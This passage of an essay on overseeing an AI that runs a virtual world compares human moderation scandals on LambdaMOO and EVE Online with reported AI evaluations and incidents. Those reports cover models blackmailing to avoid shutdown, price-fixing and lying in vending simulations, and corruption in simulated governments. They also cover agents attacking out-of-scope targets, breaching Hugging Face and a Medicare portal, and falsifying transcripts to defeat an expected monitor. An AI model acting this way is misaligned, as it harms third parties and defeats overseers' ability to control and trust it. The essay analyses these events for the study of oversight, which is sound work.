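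An operator might likewise describe its managing AI as a technician that keeps the world running and carries out whatever residents vote for. But if residents vote to limit each household to one shop, the AI still has to decide whether two friends who share a house are a household, whether a market stall is a shop, and what happens to a family that already owns three. If the servers run short of memory, it has to choose whose buildings load slowly. Making these decisions puts the AI in a position of trust, even if the operator calls it a technician.

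LambdaMOO also shows that a binding vote may do little to constrain the people in charge. The wizards ran the database, and users had no means of enforcing a ballot result if the wizards stopped agreeing to follow it.

### The blueprint case in EVE Online

EVE Online had about 200,000 players in 2007, all in one galaxy, where alliances of thousands fought over territory for months at a time. CCP, which ran the game, let players rob and betray one another, but it had pledged to treat them equally. CCP's employees also played, and they kept secret which characters were theirs.

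One of these employees, CCP t20, belonged to an alliance called Band of Brothers. In *On Recent Allegations* (2007), he admitted that he had unlawfully obtained six blueprints in June 2006, and he listed them by name. A blueprint lets an alliance make its own ships or ammunition instead of buying them. He denied the other accusations and said he had acted alone.

CCP's chief executive, Hilmar Petursson, posting as CCP Hellmar (2007), wrote in *The Commitment* that the company had known about the case since the previous summer, when a routine investigation of developer accounts uncovered it. CCP usually dismissed employees for this kind of misconduct, but this time the people in charge were lenient. Petursson said he would have acted differently.

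The players found out because of a spy called Kugutsumen, who was interviewed by the games magazine The Escapist. He broke into alliances' private forums as a hobby and had sold what he learned to their rivals. On Band of Brothers' forum he found messages suggesting that some of the alliance's senior members worked for CCP, and he identified one of them as t20. He offered to help CCP find out what had happened, but it banned five of his accounts, so he published what he had found.

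CCP's moderators set the official forum to delete posts containing certain keywords. The community manager told Kugutsumen that he had to take down his allegations before they could discuss anything. CCP then announced that its investigation was complete, in a statement that described a seven-month-old case in which players had learned an employee's identity but didn't mention blueprints. The developer confessed on 9 February 2007, the same day as Petursson's post, and still had his job at that point.

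CCP's internal inspection found the misconduct within weeks, but the result went to managers who had reasons to keep it quiet, and nobody outside the company could tell that they had done so.

The company first strengthened its internal checks. It had begun to set up an Internal Affairs unit in January 2007, and in February it introduced the unit's director, Arkanon, a former game administrator. The Escapist's *JumpGate* quotes his description of the job. He could read every available log, query the database, interview staff and close any account. He reported to the chief operating officer, and an internal committee reviewed his decisions. Even the leader of GoonSwarm, an alliance hostile to Band of Brothers, approved of the appointment. Kugutsumen remained banned, but now only under a rule against making CCP's services more difficult or expensive to run.

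CCP Arkanon had far better access than any outsider was likely to get, but he worked for CCP, the company he was investigating. On 25 May 2007 players began posting three new allegations, and four days later he rejected all of them in *IA investigation update* (CCP Arkanon, 2007). One was that an employee had joined a player group to spy on it. Arkanon found that the employee had joined to fix a fault, and he published a request for technical help and the internal emails that followed, which support his finding. But he also defended the company in the same document. He called the complaints a "coordinated and hostile attack", counted more than 4,000 forum posts, and said CCP's lawyers would look into them. He may have been right about all three allegations, but many players still didn't trust CCP.

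### From elected auditors to an advisory council

A week later Petursson proposed outside oversight, saying that a government accused of corruption can't just keep denying it. Schiesel (2007) reported in the *New York Times* article *In a Virtual Universe, the Politics Turn Real* that players would elect nine overseers that autumn, with university observers monitoring the vote. CCP would regularly fly the nine to Iceland to audit its operations and report back to the players.

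In a 2007 post on the blog Terra Nova, the anthropologist Thomas Malaby compared the idea to the commissions that oversee gambling. He argued that when people risk real capital in an environment someone else designed, the public has an interest in making sure it is fair. He also noted that the plan was unusual, since developers normally kept players at a distance.

Others doubted that it would work. The game designer Raph Koster, in *Eve democratic?*, pointed out that nobody can detect corruption by walking around an office, because dishonest administrators don't leave evidence on display. He said that only careful monitoring of logs can find it, and that CCP already had a department for that. He added that companies fly people out mainly because meeting face to face improves people's impressions of each other. Koster wanted elected players to help set policy instead, perhaps with a power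 to approve changes before release. A commenter called Richard replied that even this would not be real power, since CCP would follow the players' decisions only as long as it wanted to.

CCP dropped the audit before anyone voted. In November 2007, CCP's *The Council of Stellar Management*, which announced a white paper on the plan, called the new council an "official conduit" for players' comments and requests and no longer described it as a form of democracy. CCP's *What is this Council of Stellar Management anyway?* explained that the council would have no formal powers within the company. Members would serve six months and meet CCP once in Iceland. CCP promised to answer their questions honestly and to publish its answers to the topics they sent in by mail.

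The first election for EVE Online's Council of Stellar Management ended on 16 May 2008. *CCP Announces Election Results for EVE Online's Council of Stellar Management* (Svarthol, 2008) lists the delegates' tasks as discussing issues, offering suggestions and exchanging ideas. Votes came from almost 25,000 accounts, about 11% of the 220,000 subscriptions CCP claimed at the time.

The Escapist covered the council's first summit, three days of talks chaired by an official from the University of Iceland. The delegates proposed many small changes to the game's interface, which disappointed CCP's designers, who had hoped for more strategic proposals. Its report does not mention logs, staff accounts or the blueprint case.

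The council's later charter, published by CCP and covering changes up to about 2015, gives members much more access than they had in 2008 but still includes nothing like an audit.

| | Plan of June 2007 | Charter, with changes to about 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' task | Audit CCP and look for favouritism | Pass on players' views and comment on planned features |
| What they may see | "Every nook and cranny" of the company | Development plans, internal planning software, regular meetings with staff |
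| What they may tell players | What the audit found | Whatever a non-disclosure agreement allows |
| What they may decide | Nothing specified | Nothing: they have a voice but no vote |
| Who travels to Iceland | All nine elected members | Up to ten members, four chosen by voters' ballots and the rest by CCP |

In September 2026, CCP's *The Council of Stellar Management* page described the council as a "player advocacy group" that advises and assists CCP, with ten elected members and two whom CCP selects from the top 20 candidates. Members have no right to inspect activity logs or employees' accounts, and they have no role in investigating staff. The council seems never to have audited the company.

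Advice can still have some effect. In an interview excerpted in Boing Boing's *EVE Online tries the World of Democracycraft experiment* (2008), the speaker credits the council with getting CCP to give several changes higher priority. One delegate at the first summit thought the council could use the press to force the company to act if necessary. In Game Developer's *Letting players govern* (2012), the council's chairman, a player known as The Mittani, calls it a powerful advocate for players and a check on developers' hubris.

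But CCP also had power over the council. It ran background checks on candidates, required them to sign the non-disclosure agreement, and could dismiss a member for any material breach of its rules. *The Lawless Frontier of Deep Space* (de Zwart and Humphreys, 2014) reports that CCP suspended The Mittani from the game for 30 days and excluded him from the council for comments he made outside the game about another player. He may well have deserved it, but a company shouldn't be able to decide alone whether its overseer stays in office.

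Game Informer's *US Politician Banned From Eve Online After Corruption Scandal* (2019) reported that CCP had permanently banned a council member, Brian Schoeneman, for using confidential information to profit in the game, after other council members reported their suspicions. PC Gamer's *The real-life lobbyist who was banned from EVE Online for corruption proven innocent* reported that a few weeks later CCP admitted it had been wrong and lifted the bans on him and two other players. CCP had judged the complaint, imposed the penalty and reviewed its own decision. Its honest review corrected the mistake, but Schoeneman had no independent body to appeal to. Some platforms have since set up such bodies.

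### Whether large groups would capture the elections

Players raised another objection as soon as Petursson announced the plan. Koster quotes a commenter on another designer's blog who sarcastically predicted that the auditors would be "favored stooges" of the biggest player groups. Since the scandal was about favouritism towards a big alliance, an audit by that alliance's friends would have been worthless.

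The voting rules made this a real risk. Each active account had a vote, so a player with five accounts had five. Turnout was low, and an alliance could tell its members to vote. In 2013 CCP adopted the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates and a bloc wins seats roughly in proportion to its size. With 14 seats, a candidate needs just over a fifteenth of the votes to be certain of winning one. If 25,000 accounts voted, as in 2008, that would be 1,667 votes, and an alliance with 7,500 voting accounts would be sure of four seats.

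Later events only partly support the objection. The first council included a GoonSwarm member, who told The Escapist that "most EVE players are stupid", and The Mittani was a leader of one of the game's largest coalitions. But soon after the first summit, CCP increased the penalties for a tactic GoonSwarm was famous for. GoonSwarm's seat evidently didn't prevent that change, though CCP may already have been preparing it, so it doesn't prove that the council stood up to GoonSwarm.

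Koster's answer to capture was to guarantee seats to different kinds of player and add others elected by the whole population. That would probably help an advisory council more than an auditing one, because a GoonSwarm member who checked the logs for cheating by employees would also learn where rival alliances keep their fleets. Similarly, in the managing AI's world, a shopkeeper on the council could read her competitors' accounts. Residents could avoid this by electing people to choose inspectors who have no stake in the world. Only the inspectors would read the logs, and they would report their findings to the people the residents elected.

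### When the manager is an AI

Two cases can't show how often administrators abuse their powers. These became famous because something went wrong, and an administrator who behaved well, or cheated without being caught, would have left no comparable record. They also don't show whether elected auditors would have succeeded, since CCP never let any start work. Both worlds were also places people visited for fun and could leave, though some had put years into them.

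These cases are more useful as evidence of how misconduct comes to light. On LambdaMOO, anyone who looked up Bungle's name after his character was deleted learned that no such player existed. In EVE, CCP employees who checked on their colleagues caught the developer first, and Kugutsumen caught him again on a forum that CCP didn't run. When CCP deleted posts on its own forum, players continued the discussion elsewhere.

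The managing AI could close most of these routes. It has no colleagues who might notice something odd in the accounts, refuse to go along with it, or talk to a reporter. And since the residents' forums would probably run on its own system, the AI could watch a resident with Kugutsumen's talents search for evidence and delete that evidence.

The wizards, who were human administrators, gave up their social powers partly because settling quarrels had worn them out. As a result, users had a share in government for a few years. An operator whose AI can settle 10,000 quarrels a day would not face the same pressure to share power.

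The managing AI could also do damage on a much larger scale. The EVE developer took six blueprints, and JoeFeedback deleted one account after listening to people argue all evening. The AI could alter every lease in the world overnight. If it made just one decision a day about each of its 100,000 residents, it would make 1.4 million decisions in the two weeks that LambdaMOO allowed for a single ballot. Residents could vote on the AI's general rules, but they would need a much faster way to stop it while it was breaking them.

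An AI is easier to examine than a wizard in one respect, because an inspector with access to it can give it the same expulsion case a hundred times, changing only whether the accused resident has criticised the operator, and compare the decisions. Nobody could have rerun the evening of the meeting to see whether JoeFeedback would have deleted a friend.

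## Tests of AI systems given access and discretion

Before anyone gives an AI real authority, researchers can also put it in a simulated role, give it powers it could misuse, and repeat the situation many times. In these tests, models have played office staff, shopkeepers, government ministries and security testers. Some models broke rules or deceived people in each role, but the rates range from zero to 100% depending on the model, the role and the instructions.

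### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the best-known early test of this kind, "Agentic Misalignment", in 2025. The company had already disclosed that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor in a simulated environment to prevent its own shutdown. It then tested 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, in various simulated scenarios. According to a summary of the results reprinted as survey material in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios some took actions that could lead to a person's death. Models from every major developer in the study did at least some of this.

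The misconduct appeared when a model had a lot of autonomy, something blocked its goal, and a harmful act could get around the obstacle. The operator of a virtual world could create these conditions by accident, for example by telling the managing AI to keep the world running and then letting it read a message about its replacement. But Anthropic chose scenarios that contained this conflict, so they can't be used to estimate how often an AI in ordinary use would face one.

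The summary attributes the behaviour to deliberate strategy and compares the models to a trusted employee who turns against the company. That is a claim about motive, which is harder to establish than behaviour. A model might blackmail a supervisor because it has a lasting preference for staying switched on, or because the scenario resembles stories in which someone in its position uses blackmail. Both are misconduct, and the supervisor is no better off in the second case. The difference matters more to whoever retrains the model, because a lasting preference would probably show up in many other situations.

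### Simulated businesses

The company Andon Labs has tested successive models on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending machine business. According to Epoch AI, the model in the second version manages stock, prices, orders and negotiations with suppliers for a simulated year, and some of the suppliers try to cheat it. The main score is an average over five runs. A variant called Vending-Bench Arena puts several models in charge of competing machines at the same location.

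Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena and raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism reported that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied doing so several simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals desperate for stock. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.6 and two later Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, engaged in deceptive and power-seeking business practices, including lying about refunds. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and engaged in none of the other practices.

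The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices. When it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start price collusion. In other business simulations that Andon Labs ran internally, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

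Andon Labs then had Claude Opus 5 compete with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) explains that the models could email one another under pseudonyms, and began coordinating prices once they learned that their machines would be on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but it later proposed setting price floors and dividing up products.

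The broken truces are weak evidence of misconduct, because customers benefit when a cartel falls apart, and a model that joins more truces has more to break. Opus 5's treatment of suppliers and customers is clearer evidence. It invented competing quotes when it negotiated, and it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. A managing AI under orders to keep its world solvent could treat residents similarly when they claim compensation after a fault destroys their shops. Each refusal might look reasonable on its own, and each resident would see only her own claim.

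Opus 5 also finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. An operator comparing the three models on profit alone would have picked the one that broke the most agreements. But dishonesty may not have earned the money. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and performed worse, but Andon Labs found that at its highest effort setting it had to condense its memory more than twice as often as Opus 4.7 did. That alone could explain its weaker year.

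These results come from simulations, unlike those of Project Vend, an earlier trial in which a Claude model ran a real shop. They show that a model can keep deceiving people over months of routine work without being threatened with shutdown. They also show that good behaviour in one model may not carry over to the next, so an operator that replaced Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 in its virtual world would have to test Fable 5 from scratch.

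### Simulated societies

A shopkeeper has little power over anyone who can shop elsewhere. In a few experiments, models make and enforce rules for a group, which is closer to the role of the managing AI.

In GovSim, a simulation from 2024, several AI agents share a fishery, a pasture or the burden of pollution, and the resource collapses unless they restrain themselves. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models kept the resource going, and most of the failures occurred because the models couldn't reason about long-term consequences. An inspector who looked only for bad intentions would miss this lack of competence. The agents also all had the same role and the same rights to harvest, so none of them was in a position of trust over the others.

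*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) adds lawmaking to the fishery. In each round, five agents choose how much to catch, discuss rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can fine an agent for catching too much, move resources between agents or remove an agent from the group. In the harshest setting, fishing cannot support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing a member, but almost never passed them.

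The agents' restraint may owe as much to the voting procedure as to their character, since each proposal needed support from agents who might be removed next. It may not show, then, that models are reluctant to expel people, and the managing AI can expel a resident without asking anyone. The experimenters also found that they could steer the agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves and others, so an operator's instructions might do the same.

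In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) gave models formal government offices. Each run had 21 to 28 agents playing institutions such as a treasury, a central bank and a parliament, each with its own objectives and authority. The agents could act, send messages and transfer resources, while a separate program worked out the results. The runs used three systems of government, which are simplified templates and do not represent real countries. The "communist" system concentrates power in the executive, the "socialist" system has an elected legislature and formal roles for labour organisations, and the "federal" system separates the branches of government.

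Each of six models completed 8 to 12 runs in each system. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored segments of the transcripts for 14 categories of corruption, including bribery, falsified records and selective enforcement of rules. A run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment passed the threshold. Severe corruption required a higher score on a narrower set of offences, such as bribery and embezzlement. The table gives the share of runs with any governance failure, then the share with severe corruption.

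| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "Federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 40%, 10% | 10%, 0% | 80%, 40% |
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5%, 50% | 30%, 10% | 75%, 16.7% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100%, 60% | 70%, 30% | 90%, 50% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100%, 70% | 100%, 80% | 90%, 70% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100%, 80% | 100%, 50% | 100%, 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail nearly every time. Their figures support this only in part. Claude's failure rate rises from 10% in the socialist system to 80% in the federal one, but within the socialist system, the rate is 10% for Claude and 100% for three of the Qwen models. They also suggest that a sufficiently capable model can overwhelm any structure, but the only model with severe corruption in every run was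 the small Qwen3.5-4B, and the far more capable Claude 4.5 Sonnet did much better.

The federal result weakens the case for making the managing AI safe by surrounding it with AI officials. Claude did worse in the federal system, which had courts, a legislature and an audit office, than under a concentrated executive. The same model played the officials and those who were supposed to check them, so they probably shared the same weaknesses. The federal system also had the most agents, and one offence by any of them failed the run, so it may simply have had more chances to fail.

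The measurements are rough, too. With ten runs, an observed rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. When people checked 200 segments, they agreed with 82% of the judge's findings of corruption, and the judge had caught 74% of the cases they found. A run had about 156 segments on average, if all 28,112 belonged to the 180 runs in the table. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of segments, it would fail 79% of honest runs. It can't have made mistakes that often everywhere, because it found no corruption in nine of Claude's ten socialist runs. But errors could still account for some of the highest rates.

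The general pattern was the same without the political labels and in a simulated stock market, though those checks used only GPT-5 mini. The safeguards included a charter with the instructions "No bribes. Disclose conflicts. Cite rules. No collusion." Vedanta and Kumaraguru say such measures helped in some settings but didn't reliably prevent severe failures. However, they list the planned comparison of safeguards as not yet reported. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can abuse public office than that any particular constitution would stop them.

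### Attacks outside the permitted scope

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had examined before its release. The model was assigned a security test with a limited scope, but in 29.2% of runs it completed a supply-chain attack on software outside that scope. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people build on, so that the damage reaches them too. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

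According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. The attacks took place in a simulation. The model's cyber classifiers, separate programs meant to block this kind of activity, were off, so the figures describe the model without one of OpenAI's usual protections.

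Ambiguous instructions explain only some of the attacks. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local parts of the environment, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of these attacks. The managing AI would need someone to say no when it asked to read a street's private messages, since it could take a stock reply as permission.

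A model needs both skill and a willingness to break the rules to complete an attack, so GPT-5.5's score of zero could mean that it respected the limits or that it tried and failed. An operator that switches to a more capable model might therefore see more misconduct even if the new model is no more inclined to it.

AISI's main caveat is that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. A model that spots a simulation may behave well because it is being examined, or attack freely because nobody can get hurt, so the test could understate or overstate the risk. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. It had some reason for concern, since agents in one of its own evaluations that summer took unsanctioned action against real targets in 10 of 122 runs.

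OpenAI had found the opposite in its own test. It gave models a difficult or impossible task and recorded whether they went beyond the authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time without its production safeguards and that Astra never did.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: goes beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completes an out-of-scope supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

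An operator would conclude from OpenAI's result alone that Astra was much the safer choice, and from AISI's alone the reverse. Both results could be accurate. OpenAI based its test on an incident in which its agents had broken into the platform Hugging Face. A developer can train against a kind of breach it knows about, so Astra may have learned to avoid that kind without learning to respect limits in general. AISI also found past incidents useful for designing tests, but it warned that evaluators must find new kinds of failure too, which it called an urgent and open problem.

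The rate of misconduct in service depends both on these percentages and on how often an AI meets a situation like the one in the test. Suppose the managing AI makes 100,000 decisions a day, and one in a million puts it in a position like Astra's. It would face such a situation every ten days and, at AISI's rate of 29.2%, commit a serious breach about every 34 days. If only one decision in 100 million were like that, a breach would come about every nine years. A safeguard that stopped 99% of the attempts in the first case would have the same effect. Laboratory tests can measure the breach rate, but the operator has to get the frequency of such situations and the safeguard's success rate from records of the AI's actual work.

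### How developers rate their own models

In the safety documents it published with Astra, OpenAI rates the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it acts more in line with what its developers and users intend. OpenAI also says Astra is better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI trained the model, designed many of the tests and sells access to the result, so it has the same conflict of interest as an operator reviewing its own expulsions, though this doesn't make the rating wrong.

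Some outside evidence supports this. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes mixed findings from Apollo Research, an independent evaluation group, including that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol did. Apollo and OpenAI had also reported in September 2025 that training could reduce covert behaviour in models. So it is plausible that OpenAI's work on Astra produced real improvements, even if they didn't extend to the situation AISI devised.

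On 28 September 2026, the day AISI published its findings on Astra, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", and that it also fell short in how it told users about its work. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to exceed its authority without checking back for instructions.

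The decision went against OpenAI's plan to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, which makes it more believable that the company's internal standards can affect a release. But outsiders have little way to judge those standards. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations but doesn't name them, and press accounts of the decision gave no failure rates.

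Jain also said that the model had improved in one respect, "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports this gain alongside the failures. The gain and the failures may be connected, since a model that gives up less easily might also be less likely to stop when it is denied access. Jain said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. A managing AI that never gave up on a residents' dispute would be useful, unless the only way to settle it was to read messages the AI had no permission to open.

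OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. OpenAI found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve.

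OpenAI gave poor reporting as one of its reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Seven weeks later, it released a model that reported obstacles less fully than GPT-6 Astra had. The new model may still have been much better than the shelved one, but without scores for both on the same test, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model improved or OpenAI changed its standard for release.

OpenAI's guide for developers suggests telling GPT-6.2 Astra to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check in before doing anything irreversible or destructive.

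## What happened when AI agents exceeded their authority

OpenAI published that advice about four months after its own agents broke into another company's servers without asking anyone. Several organisations disclosed incidents of this kind in 2026. Their accounts are useful here mainly because they show who noticed each incident, how long that took, and when the people affected found out.

### The attack on Hugging Face

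In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment with no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the platform's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

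Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and had cut off the agents' access by 13 July. Three days later it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains that Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still couldn't tell which model had produced them. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

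Two days after that, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When they contacted Hugging Face, the company said it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. The two companies had been investigating the same incident separately. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection on 20 July and announced it publicly the next day.

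OpenAI had seen parts of the problem more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board to communicate with other agents, and found agents on the internet that should have had no access to it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to agents in the same kind of security test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared system. They took the system offline and blocked some of the routes the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

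OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Its monitoring worked, but according to its report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents, who could have stopped the tests, either didn't know about the message board or didn't appreciate its significance at the time. At CCP, by contrast, managers understood what their investigators had found and kept it quiet.

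The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An operator that keeps its monitor on the same network as the managing AI could lose control of both at once.

### An investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI brought in METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three people learned in six days at OpenAI's premises. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts. This was far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis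 to AI agents, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had started with a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they looked for a way to make the scoring program pass them anyway. Within hours they could produce the right answer to any task. But they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts to check how they had got it. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had never set up, as far as METR knows.

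Some of the agents researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort, and METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the simpler explanation that they were looking for the solutions online.

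The difference matters little to Hugging Face, but it matters to anyone who plans to inspect an AI. An agent that is only trying to get the answers has no particular reason to tamper with its records. On METR's account, the agents tampered with the records because they expected someone to read them. The inspection game in an earlier section assumes that the chance of being checked makes abuse less attractive, but here that chance made concealment more attractive instead.

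OpenAI decided what METR could investigate. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI also excluded its response and planned fixes, so METR couldn't examine why staff had let the tests continue. OpenAI had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It limited METR to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company had included more than 100.

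METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the published text notes it. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and says this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, which are unflattering to OpenAI, but investigators who depend on companies for future access have a reason to soften their criticism.

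The arrangement did improve over time. The original plan was for a two-day visit. METR questioned how OpenAI had selected the transcripts and then pointed out gaps in them, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it a fuller set. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, which would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

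### The Australian Medicare portal

The second incident was much smaller and took far longer to come to light. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. One of the sites it used was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was allowed to read the published figures, but when the portal blocked some of its requests, it got around the block and read files that weren't public.

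These files held aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who called the impact "relatively minor". He also said the agent's visits to three other Australian sites appeared entirely normal.

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November make it possible to follow the case almost by the hour. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct this sequence, in Australian time:

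1. The agent got into the portal early on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States, which is why some reports give that date).
2. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. It found it in a retrospective review of "billions" of agent runs.
3. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
4. Services Australia's security staff read the email the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.
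5. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the Medicare hack on 24 September, SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that morning. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts" during the four weeks between its discovery and its email, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

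Some of that time may have been necessary, because staff had to work out what one agent among a great many had done on a foreign government's website. But OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August, and an email to a public tip line was an odd way to tell a government that one of its systems had been broken into. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* reports that even after the email, officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September.

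The government also had reasons to keep quiet for a while. When staff heard that OpenAI might soon publish details of other incidents, the security chief at Services Australia said he would ask the company to agree not to announce this one without mutual consent. He may only have wanted time to secure the system. But an outside overseer of the virtual world could also have reasons to keep quiet, since a council that failed to notice the AI reading private messages would be embarrassed when residents found out.

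No law required OpenAI to tell anyone about the breach. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that disclosure was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a legal duty to report.

### Agents that left their test environments

Outside evaluators have also lost control of agents. On 25 July AISI began a security evaluation in which agents were allowed to attack only a simulated network. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI later acknowledged that it hadn't explicitly told the agents what they could and couldn't do online besides downloading tools, which may have contributed to these actions.

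AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August. OpenAI (2026) published an account the next day, attributing two of the 19 actions to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to another lab's models. As the operator, AISI ran the agents, noticed the problem and investigated its own mistake.

The same account describes an incident at Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In one test, the target's made-up name happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and added that models from other labs had been involved in related incidents.

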